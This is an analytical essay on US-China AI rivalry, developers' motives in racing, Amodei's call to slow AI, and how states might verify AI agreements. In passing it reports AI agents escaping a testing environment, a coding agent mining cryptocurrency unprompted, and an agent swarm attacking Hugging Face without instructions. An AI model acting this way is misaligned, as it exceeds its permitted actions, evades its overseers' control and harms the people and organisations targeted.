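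Some arguments for American acceleration do not assume that China is racing now. In June 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should stay well ahead, partly so that it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. His argument requires only that China could catch up and might later want to. Rendall and colleagues reply that if China is not racing, an American race could persuade it to start. They also doubt that China would let the United States reach superintelligence first. The two sides disagree partly about whether Chinese intentions are fixed or depend on what the United States does, and today's policy documents contain little evidence about that.

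China's shortage of computing power makes its intentions still harder to judge. The Hindustan Times reports an estimate that China has one-seventh as much as America. A government with so little might emphasise practical applications because it prefers them, or because it cannot yet do anything else. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that China is racing, and a 90% chance that it would emphasise applications if it were not. If a racing China with plenty of chips would have a 30% chance of emphasising applications, seeing that emphasis lowers her estimate that China is racing to 25%. If a shortage of chips raises the 30% to 70%, her estimate falls only to about 44%.

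China's behaviour as the chip shortage eases would be more informative. If it used most of its new chips to train a few very large models in secret, the case that it is racing would be much stronger. DeepSeek and several other Chinese companies have published their models, which points the other way, because a company seeking a decisive lead loses something when rivals can copy its work. However, a company that is behind has less to lose by publishing and may attract customers.

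### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Companies often distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute between the United States and China is about distilling a rival's model.

The Hindustan Times reports that on 8 September 2026 the FBI and the National Security Agency said Chinese labs were systematically harvesting data from their American rivals, and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation was normal industry practice and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished Chinese labs. Two days later Anthropic alleged that some Chinese labs had routed their users to its Claude model to capture the exchanges as training data. It said some of these users came from China's armed forces and defence companies and had entered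 weapons plans and sensitive surveillance data.

If the accusations are accurate, Chinese labs wanted to close the gap and were willing to take what they needed. Their motive is less clear, because distillation is a cheap way both to build a useful commercial product and to stay in a race. It probably works better for approaching a leader than for passing one, because the model being trained mostly learns what the stronger model can already do.

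The claim that the government knew about the practice also does not show that officials ordered it. German and American agents in Samoa in the 1880s, for example, did not always act on instructions. The military users are ambiguous evidence too, because a planned intelligence operation would hardly have fed Chinese weapons plans into an American company's model. At least some of those users may not have known where their questions were going.

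Both governments can interpret the episode to fit what they already believe. Officials in Washington can see organised theft that justifies tighter chip controls, while those in Beijing can see a complaint about normal business practice from a competitor whose chief executive also wants those controls.

### From a text to an intention

A published text may be aimed at foreigners. CSET acknowledges that critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", which is one reason it studies technical journals. Bresnick thinks the experts who write in these journals are unlikely to mislead deliberately, because they write mainly for other Chinese experts. But they may not know about secret programmes, and censors can remove articles they dislike. Self-censorship could also make the experts seem to agree more than they do.

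Articles in favour of a technology also outnumber those against it because people who doubt that it will transform war usually write about something else. One exception in the Lancaster study is an article by Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. A foreign reader who counted articles would conclude that few Chinese officers share their doubts, but many may have doubts they haven't written about.

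Translation can change what China's AI programme appears to aim for. In April 2023 a summary of a meeting of the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators can render this as "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), which suggests a race to match human ability, or as "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. Lu's claim that China's strategic documents avoid the concept of AGI depends partly on which translation is used. Tsinghua's researchers and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have produced three reports on AI terminology during their unofficial talks, which suggests they consider the problem serious.

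The footnotes in secondary accounts are also worth checking, because some don't identify a source. Yuan cites a 2025 Chinese journal article when he describes Chinese fears about nuclear launchers. But the footnote to his preceding claim, that American military AI would feed an arms race and increase the risk of nuclear use, reads only "Chinese sources here".

Writers on each side tend to quote the other side's most alarming statements. Americans cite Liu on overtaking competitors, while Beijing Review's *Beyond the AI 'race' metaphor* (2026) cites OpenAI's statement that AI is a race America "can and must win". Such quotations are accurate but unrepresentative, and they can influence policy. CSET's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), for example, uses the PLA's procurement requests as evidence. Chinese writers can then cite such restrictions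 as proof that America wants to hold their country back.

The Beijing Review essay calls this process a technological security dilemma, in which American restrictions encourage Chinese self-reliance and Chinese progress encourages further restrictions. Beijing Review is a state magazine, and the argument suits a government that wants the restrictions lifted. Rendall and colleagues, who do not share that interest, reach a similar conclusion, so the magazine's ties to the state are not a reason to reject the argument.

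### Shared fears

Chinese and American officials both worry about AI systems that act against their makers' wishes. Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, has said that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. In September 2026 a Chinese internet regulator warned of "extreme loss of control" after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a testing environment. China has had incidents of its own, including an Alibaba coding agent that mined cryptocurrency without being told to.

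Both sides also fear accidental war. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. According to CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, many Chinese defence experts fear that military AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, even to nuclear war. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua adds that governments may mistake a technical failure for a deliberate attack as systems become more autonomous and harder to understand. Officials can recognise this danger without agreeing about superintelligence or about which country is ahead.

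But they often disagree about where the danger comes from. The Hindustan Times reports that Chinese officials see America as the main source of AI safety threats. China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that "certain countries" could now use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons, and that "hostile forces" were using AI to spread political rumours. Chen fears misuse by enemies and says little about systems that escape everyone's control. Beijing Review reports that when Xi and Trump met later that month, they agreed to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which also sounds more like a promise about how people use AI than about how AI systems behave.

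The rival-dominance and loss-of-control threat models overlap most clearly on self-improvement, which could give a rival a decisive lead or produce systems that nobody controls. Xue's limit on unsupervised self-improvement would therefore address both fears. But it would probably constrain the leading country most, so an American official who thinks mainly about dominance might see it as a way to slow America down. Chinese officials likewise worry that American safety proposals are a pretext for preserving America's lead.

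## How AI developers read their rivals' intentions

The companies that build the most advanced AI systems also have to judge one another, and some of their private judgements are already public. Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI led to the release of many of its founders' emails about ten years or less after they were written, whereas historians waited decades for the Warsaw Pact's files.

### The founders' emails

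On 25 May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If someone was going to develop it anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email is the first in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI later that year.

Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes Musk writing in 2016 that DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Musk wrote that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

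By 2017 Musk's co-founders suspected him of similar ambitions. He wanted to be chief executive, and Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman warned him that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". According to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*, they added that he had denied wanting such control, but that the negotiations had shown them how much control mattered to him.

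The founders evidently thought that whoever controlled AGI might gain enormous power, which is the rival-dominance threat model applied to companies and individuals. Their emails are poor evidence of what Hassabis wanted, because Musk's description of DeepMind's philosophy is only his opinion. The 2017 dispute suggests that distance was not the main cause of mistrust, since the founders had worked together for more than a year.

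Both sides in the lawsuit had reasons to choose emails that helped them and little to gain from publishing friendly ones, so the collection probably exaggerates the founders' mistrust. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI published some of the emails in a post that described Musk as lashing out after he had failed to make the company part of Tesla. The lawsuit could not have influenced what Altman wrote in 2015, but he may have written what he thought would persuade Musk, and the 2017 warning to Musk was also part of a negotiation. The Verge reports that the lawsuit also made public entries from Brockman's diary. A diary is usually better evidence of belief than a letter to an opponent, although lawyers still choose which pages to quote.

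### Why a frightened developer races

A developer that fears losing control of AI may still race to build it if it trusts itself more than its rivals. Let R be the chance of disaster if a rival builds the decisive system first, and O the chance if the developer does. Suppose the rival will certainly be first unless the developer races, and that racing gives the developer a probability p of winning. Racing also adds a danger d, because everyone has less time for safety work. The chance of disaster is R without racing and pO + (1 − p)R + d with it, so racing makes the world safer only if

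p(R − O) > d

Suppose, for illustration, that R is 30%, O is 10%, p is 0.5 and d is 5 percentage points. Racing then lowers the chance of disaster from 30% to 25%. But if the developer is actually as dangerous as its rival, racing raises the chance to 35%. The rival may be making the same calculation with the roles reversed, and both can sincerely believe they are the safer company, though at most one is right.

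In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a further reason for staying in front. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which one company's good practices lead others to adopt them. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He thinks this works better for the leading company, but he admits being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is therefore also drawing others into a race to superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still woefully inadequate. In terms of the inequality, he thinks Amodei underestimates O and perhaps d.

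Outsiders see a company that warns of disaster while building the thing it warns about. People who regard AI as an ordinary technology see little risk of disaster, so they look for another motive. Quartz observed that an essay Amodei published in January 2026 could be read as a positioning statement as well as a threat assessment. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a mocking report on his November essay, quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who argued that regulation aimed at large developers lets incumbents write the rules and keep others out. A rival who fears dominance may instead see a bid for control, as Musk did with DeepMind. The same conduct fits all these motives, and a company can have several at once.

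### Promises that depend on a rival

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI would decide whether the rival qualified. Its founders had wanted someone other than Google to build AGI first, so they would probably have struggled to conclude that Google qualified. A developer that races because it trusts itself more than others will seldom judge that a rival meets such a condition.

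Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The change follows from the reasoning above, because a developer that is far ahead can pause and still finish first, while one that is level with its rival may only give its rival the lead by pausing. But the condition also gives Anthropic a reason to seek a lead, and its rivals cannot easily tell whether it wants one to pause or to win. If two evenly matched companies both adopt this condition, neither will pause, even if both want to.

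In June 2026, Anthropic said the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause AI development. A day earlier, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately determine the rules. OpenAI's argument could be a principled objection to self-regulation or a convenient reason to continue development until a government acts.

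### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

In January 2026, Amodei dismissed the idea of substantially slowing AI, partly because he thought authoritarian countries would keep going. On 12 September he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing down (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

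He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they could check its safety practices. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allowed.

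He was not proposing to halt the training of new models. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express, for the third step he described four levels of possible coordination with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

Amodei also wanted to keep China behind in AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. He thought a coordinated slowdown could allow more time for safety work without the United States losing its lead.

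### What the others said

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks. He promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, posted "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would leave the pace of development largely unchanged. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the full plan.

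Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he cited Meta's delay of one of its models.

President Trump called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. In *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*, Hsiao (2026) reports that European governments said halting AI was not an option, although Amodei had not asked for a halt.

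Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (Korea Times, 2026) also quotes the state-run Global Times, which said the essay might appear to be about safety but was in essence a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* (Morales, 2026) reports that another state newspaper, China Daily, described it as an attempt to hold back China's progress in AI.

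### What can be inferred about motive

Commercial interest predicts the companies' statements badly, even though it is an obvious explanation for them. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that other companies will struggle to catch up. If he is right, Musk and Zuckerberg were in similar positions, but one praised the essay and the other saw no need for a slowdown. A company that is behind could welcome a slowdown because it would restrain the leaders, or oppose it because it would keep them ahead.

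Critics had more to say about Amodei's own interests. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. He attributes his change of mind between January and September to faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face, but a slowdown may also have become more attractive to Anthropic as its commercial position improved. All of these developments had happened by September, so the timing alone doesn't favour either explanation.

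According to The New Indian Express, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The newspaper's columnist answers with the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Asking for regulation would be evidence of Anthropic's sincerity if regulation would hurt the company, but on Stigler's view Anthropic risks little by asking, so the request is weak evidence of its motives.

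Anthropic's later conduct is better evidence. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Freedom Bunker reports that he called this "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new models since mid-October, so Anthropic may well have lost business by waiting. But rivals could not independently check when training would otherwise have started, and the delay also helped Amodei's campaign for a law that would slow everyone. The delay makes the pure marketing explanation less likely, but not by as much as a sacrifice that rivals could measure would have.

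### Did Beijing misread the essay?

Chinese officials and newspapers were right that Amodei wanted China to stay behind, since he had asked Washington for policies to keep it there. The Global Times also treated his safety argument as a disguise for that goal, which is harder to defend. The first two steps of his plan would restrain American companies, beginning with his own, and a plan meant only to contain China would not need them. Trump objected to those restraints and concluded that the plan would help China. He and the Global Times reached opposite conclusions because each focused on the part of the essay that threatened their own country's position.

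Amodei thinks the two aims belong together because he fears both losing control of AI and an authoritarian state using it to gain dominance. In his view, an American lead provides time to deal with the first danger without making the second more likely. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction, because if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength, the United States may not be able to control it either. Amodei could answer that this is why he wants to slow down. Bauschard's other question, how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, is harder for him to answer.

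A Chinese official could believe Amodei's essay and still object to it, because chip controls leave China just as far behind whether Amodei supports them because he fears rogue AI or because he wants American supremacy. Even a perfect understanding of his motives would not have removed the conflict, although it might have made Chinese officials more willing to discuss the dangers he described.

The essay's wording probably didn't help. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to The Straits Times, doubts that China would negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and its lead a "grave danger". He suggests stressing what both countries stand to lose. A columnist in The New Indian Express reaches a similar view using a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which two players race for a prize that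 may not exist. Their choices depend on the gap between them, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and their uncertainty about the prize. In an outcome called Subversion, the leader pauses while the other player races to catch up. The columnist thinks Amodei expects this, and says that in the model it ends when the trailing player comes to fear catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. By the columnist's count, Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. But chip supply is not one of the model's four variables, so it is a weak basis for comparing the two policies.

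Nobody outside the Chinese government knows what its leaders privately concluded. Guo's statement was milder than the Global Times editorial. Both appeared less than two weeks before a planned Trump-Xi meeting, when Beijing had reason to take a firm public position on chips. Some Western readers ignored these differences. Alberto, for example, attributes the phrase "Cold War playbook" to Xi himself, although it came from a newspaper editorial. The American and German governments made a similar mistake about each other's agents in Samoa.

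### What Chinese developers say they want

Amodei's argument about China mostly concerns the government, but companies build most of the country's leading models. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba have publicly named AGI and superintelligence as goals, so their stated ambitions resemble those of their American rivals. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that true believers run leading Chinese laboratories, which counts against the idea that these laboratories merely copy others. This may be right about the laboratories, but it is weak evidence about whether the government shares their ambitions.

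There is less evidence about whether Chinese developers fear losing control of what they build. No lawsuit has released the private emails of a Chinese laboratory's founders. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes a network of Chinese institutions, launched in February 2025, whose leading members take catastrophic risks seriously. The network mainly represents China in international discussions and did not appear to be set up to test advanced models at home. Its members' concerns are therefore a poor guide to what engineers at DeepSeek believe.

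Outsiders sometimes infer a rival's intentions from weak evidence. The cryptocurrency site CoinGape, in *China Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Plan as "Cold War Playbook"*, took DeepSeek's interest in going public as a sign that Beijing would not slow down. But Anthropic was also planning a share sale while its chief executive was asking for a slowdown.

### How companies differ from states

Developers know far more about each other's people than rival governments usually do. Amodei and several colleagues worked at OpenAI before they founded Anthropic. Engineers still move between the companies, as generals rarely do between rival states, and they take with them a good idea of what their former employers believe. But familiarity doesn't guarantee trust, since former colleagues may still distrust a company for the reasons they left it.

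Companies also sell their products, so a rival can test a new model on the day of its release. Testing shows what the model can do, but not what the developer is still training or how it uses unreleased models in its own research. Selling also makes warnings harder to interpret, because a developer that calls its technology dangerously powerful is also telling customers that it is powerful. Governments usually have no such commercial motive when they warn about their own missiles.

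The stakes also differ. A company that loses a commercial race may go bankrupt, but its staff can find other jobs, whereas a state may fear conquest. The comparison with states is closer if developers believe that the winner will control AGI and everyone else will have to live with the result. Musk seems to have thought of DeepMind this way in 2016, when it had nothing close to AGI.

Great powers have no real equivalent of the courts and regulators that oversee companies. A court can make a company hand over private papers, and a government can impose the same limit on every developer in its territory, so none has to rely on another's promise. Le Pogam objects that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials who would hold this power. Two governments can also sign a treaty to slow down together, but two American companies that agreed to do so could be breaking competition law,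 which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. An American regulator could solve much of the problem between OpenAI and Anthropic, but it would have no authority over DeepSeek.

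## Verifying agreements on AI between states with different fears

A limit on AI that applied to both OpenAI and DeepSeek would need an agreement between the American and Chinese governments, and each would want to know whether the other was keeping it. Most research on this problem is about how a state could check what a rival does with its computers without learning the rival's secrets. But governments that fear different things may also disagree about what they need to check.

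### What each government would want to see

A government that fears a rival's dominance would want to know how much computing power the rival has and how much of it the rival's armed forces use. It would care less about how carefully the rival tests its models, since it fears a powerful system that the rival controls perfectly.

A government that fears loss of control would want to monitor the training of new models, see the results of safety tests and check that safeguards work. It would also want to know about models that a developer uses only internally, since these could be dangerous long before anyone sells them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) points out that testing public products would miss such models.

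A government that sees AI as an ordinary technology has little reason to want verification of AI agreements. It would not expect foreigners to inspect its data centres any more than its banks, and would probably see a request to inspect data centres as an attempt at espionage.

Some of these wishes are much easier to satisfy than others. Baker and colleagues explain that to verify a cap on computing power, inspectors only have to ask each state which AI chips it owns and then look for hidden ones. They don't need to know what any chip is doing, as they would to verify rules about training. Rules about military use are even harder to verify. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, think states could verify detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a very limited extent. A government that fears dominance could therefore count its rival's chips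 fairly easily but learn little about what the rival's military does with them.

A government that fears losing control of AI and one that fears a rival's dominance can sometimes support the same rule. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on the computing power used in training as a stand-in for safety, because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to write a better rule. The government that fears dominance might accept such a limit because it slows its rival. The two governments could disagree later, when better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with less computing power. The one that fears loss of control would then want a lower limit. If the other country had developed the better algorithms, its government might see this demand as an attempt to take away its advantage.

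### How a demand can look like bad faith

Suppose country A fears being dominated by a rival with better AI, and country B fears losing control of AI itself. A asks B for a list of all its data centres, including military ones. B's officials wanted to talk about unsafe training, and they may suspect A of collecting targets. B then asks to examine A's training code and test results, which A's officials see as a request for secrets that would help B catch up. Both requests are sincere, but a dishonest government would have made them too. The transparency-security trade-off is worse here because neither side shares the fear that would explain the other's request.

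A's demand may be the easier to accept. Baker and colleagues note that a list of data centres is less useful to a competitor than a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate with inspections as a presumed violation, as nuclear inspectors do. This makes sense if everyone accepts the reasons for inspection. But a government that regards inspection as espionage might refuse even if it had nothing to hide, much as Saddam Hussein resisted searches of his palaces partly for his own safety.

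The fear that safety proposals hide a bid for dominance is older than AI. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed that an international organisation take control of all dangerous nuclear activities. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance.

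Similar suspicions surrounded the Trump-Xi meeting in September 2026. According to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), a social media account linked to Chinese state media said that substantive talks could begin only after the United States had shown that safety rules applied equally to its own companies. An American official who fears Chinese dominance might see this condition as a delaying tactic, while a Chinese official who has watched Washington restrict chip sales might see it as basic fairness.

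### What each method reveals

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four questions: whether a state has truthfully reported what its AI chips did, whether that work complied with the rules, whether known data centres did any unreported work, and whether there are any hidden data centres. A state that wants to cheat will do so where it is least likely to be caught. To use invented figures, if inspectors would detect 90% of violations at known data centres but only 20% of hidden data centres, a careful cheat would build a hidden one, and the whole system would be only about 20% effective.

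| Method | What it can show | What it can miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips and data centres | How much computing power a state has, and where | What the chips are doing | Some methods exist, but older chips are hard to trace |
| Monitoring training | What the chips at a known site computed | Hidden sites | Needs years of development |
| On-site inspection | Equipment at a known site | Changes between visits | Possible now |
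| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Any violation, including the planning of it | Violations by a small, loyal group | Possible now, but of uncertain reliability |

Inspectors could track AI chips from the factory to their destruction by checking random samples. Chips are easier to account for than algorithms or data because large-scale AI needs thousands of them, usually in big buildings that use a lot of electricity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates remote video inspection of data centres as relatively established, and as invasive only during setup. It also suggests that enforcing American export controls would be a chance to test methods for later international agreements. This is practical, but Chinese officials see those controls as containment and may distrust methods that Americans developed to enforce them.

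To monitor training, engineers could design chips that sign a record of what they compute. This method would reveal the most, but it relies on security features that have sometimes failed. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop to break one of Intel's security features in 2020. They estimate that replacing four million insecure chips would cost $120 billion.

Inspectors could instead attach separate devices to existing chips to record the data that passes between them or measure their power use. They could then rerun random pieces of the reported training on computers they trust and check whether the results match. These methods are less precise, so a small undeclared project could go unnoticed. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic where a data centre connects to the outside world, which avoids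 putting a device on every chip or server. The method offers evidence of how a known data centre used its computers but does not attempt to find hidden data centres.

How much of a state's secrets such monitoring exposes depends on how much information leaves the building. A test that reports only "pass" or "fail" gives away almost nothing, while a few kilobytes could leak an algorithm and terabytes could leak a whole model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes how two states could keep the output small:

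1. While a model trains, the inspected state's computers produce cryptographic commitments, which work like seals that identify data without revealing it.
2. The state later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard, where the seals show whether it has substituted anything.
3. Software tests the data and reports only the result.

The inspecting state might also want to keep some of its tests secret. A test of what a model knows about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass. Harack therefore recommends privacy for both sides. But a government that already suspects espionage may not be reassured by an arrangement that lets a rival run secret tests on its best model, even if the only output is one word.

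*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers on-site inspection deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The strictest form, with short-notice visits and destructive tests of sample hardware, is not yet feasible. The usual model is the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krawec's *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with the needs of AI governance. Nuclear inspectors can take environmental samples, but a copied AI model leaves no physical trace to sample. Visits to data centres are therefore more useful to a government that wants to count chips than to one that worries about what the chips are used to train.

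Whistleblowers could reveal violations of any kind. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4 and Google credited 1,254 with Gemini, so a large secret project would probably involve many people who could talk. Baker and colleagues suggest having employees privately compare their employer's declarations with what they know, and regularly meet inspectors in person. Such programmes need little new technology. But a state could limit a violation to a few loyal people, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the research.

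Whistleblowers and spies are also the only sources here that could report what officials were planning, so they could provide fairly direct evidence of intentions. But this makes them the hardest sources for a government that fears espionage to accept, because it cannot easily tell an employee who confides in foreign inspectors from a foreign agent.

### How soon this could work

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected the same effort to improve verification only from "very limited" to "limited". They also say states could already verify many AI agreements, but most of these involve sharing chips or knowledge, or pooling resources for a common goal. Such agreements would do little to calm a government that fears dominance or loss of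 control.

The five-year estimate allows for difficult conditions, such as fast progress in algorithms and training spread over many small data centres, so it may be too cautious. But the five years only begin once there is a serious effort. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach and another $2–10 million expected for related work, in an industry whose largest projects cost billions.

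Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but nobody has yet built or tried to break most of the systems they propose. They expect states will probably be able to get around the technical methods until research advances substantially. The two reports broadly agree, but Miles Brundage co-wrote both, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

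### What an alarm is worth

Even a working verification system will produce false alarms, and two governments can draw different conclusions from them. Suppose inspectors monitor twenty sites, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year. The chance of no false alarms that year is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so a fully compliant state would set off at least one in about 64% of years.

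Now suppose that the partner cheats at one site, and that the monitors there catch it with probability 0.8. The chance of at least one alarm is then

1 − 0.2 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 0.92

An alarm is therefore only about 1.44 times as likely if the partner is cheating as if it is complying (0.92/0.64). An observer who saw a 10% chance of cheating should raise it to about 14%, and one who saw a 50% chance should raise it to about 59%. The alarm widens the gap between their estimates from 40 percentage points to about 45.

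If the observers learn that exactly one site set off an alarm, they should not change their estimates, because with these numbers the chance of exactly one alarm is 38% whether the partner cheats or complies. A year without alarms is much better evidence, and would lower the two estimates to about 2% and 17%. But an alarm will probably make the news, while a quiet year is unlikely to.

A second check helps a great deal. Suppose inspectors return to every site that set off an alarm and run another test with the same error rates. A compliant partner would then fail both tests at some site only about 5% of the time. A confirmed alarm would raise the two observers' estimates to about 60% and 93%, so both would think cheating more likely than not. However, inspectors would catch the cheating site only 64% of the time instead of 80%. The calculation also assumes that the two tests err independently,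 though an odd but innocent project might well set off both.

Baker and colleagues recommend responding to ambiguous findings in steps. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely or ask for more intrusive access. In extreme cases, they could demand that the state switch off some of its data centres while they investigate. A government that fears loss of control would consider such a pause an obvious precaution, but one that fears a rival's dominance would see that rival gaining an advantage from an alarm that even honest states set off in most years, and might suspect the rival of exaggerating it.

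### "We can't verify"

In September 2026, David Sacks, who had been President Trump's AI czar until May and still advised him, said on Fox News that it would be impossible to verify whether China honoured any AI commitments. He contrasted this with the Cold War, saying, "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press.

Sacks's conclusion partly reflects what he fears. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he called the alarm about AI "a panic" and said China would race ahead if the United States paused. If he is right about both, America could lose its lead under an agreement that China secretly broke, while having no agreement would do little harm. Someone who fears losing control of AI would compare imperfect verification with no limits, and might accept a system that Sacks would reject.

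The main opposing arguments came before his remark. In April 2026 Harack wrote that verification was possible but not trivial. He pointed to a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic all inspected the same code, then ran it on private data from several organisations without revealing the data to one another. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* argues that such tools would let both countries control the pace of development without naively trusting each other.

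But the demonstration involved willing partners. Harack concedes that nobody designed the existing technology to withstand a great power, and that it might be foolhardy to bet against the United States or China if either tried hard to break it. Sacks was therefore roughly right about a slowdown treaty in 2026, because no tested system could have verified one, but he was wrong to suggest that this could never change. The Cold War comparison also supports him less than he thinks, because the superpowers had to develop new ways of checking missiles before they could conclude their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range weapons. Governments that accept his claim will have less reason to fund research that could disprove it.

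Some agreements may not need verification. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible, but that Trump and Xi only needed to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. An incident channel would not need inspectors either. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, David Sacks in May cited what Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed about nuclear weapons in 2024 as an earlier success in talks with China. That commitment was also unverified.

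### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Fox Business describes this as an agreement to keep AI away from nuclear weapons systems, which is a much broader promise. If a country used AI to detect incoming missiles and recommend targets while its leader still gave the order to fire, it would break the broader promise but still be consistent with what Biden and Xi affirmed.

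The statement establishes that neither government claims the right to let a machine decide on a nuclear launch, but it doesn't specify how much human control is enough. If a president has five minutes to approve a machine's recommendation and nobody has time to check it, the president makes the decision only formally.

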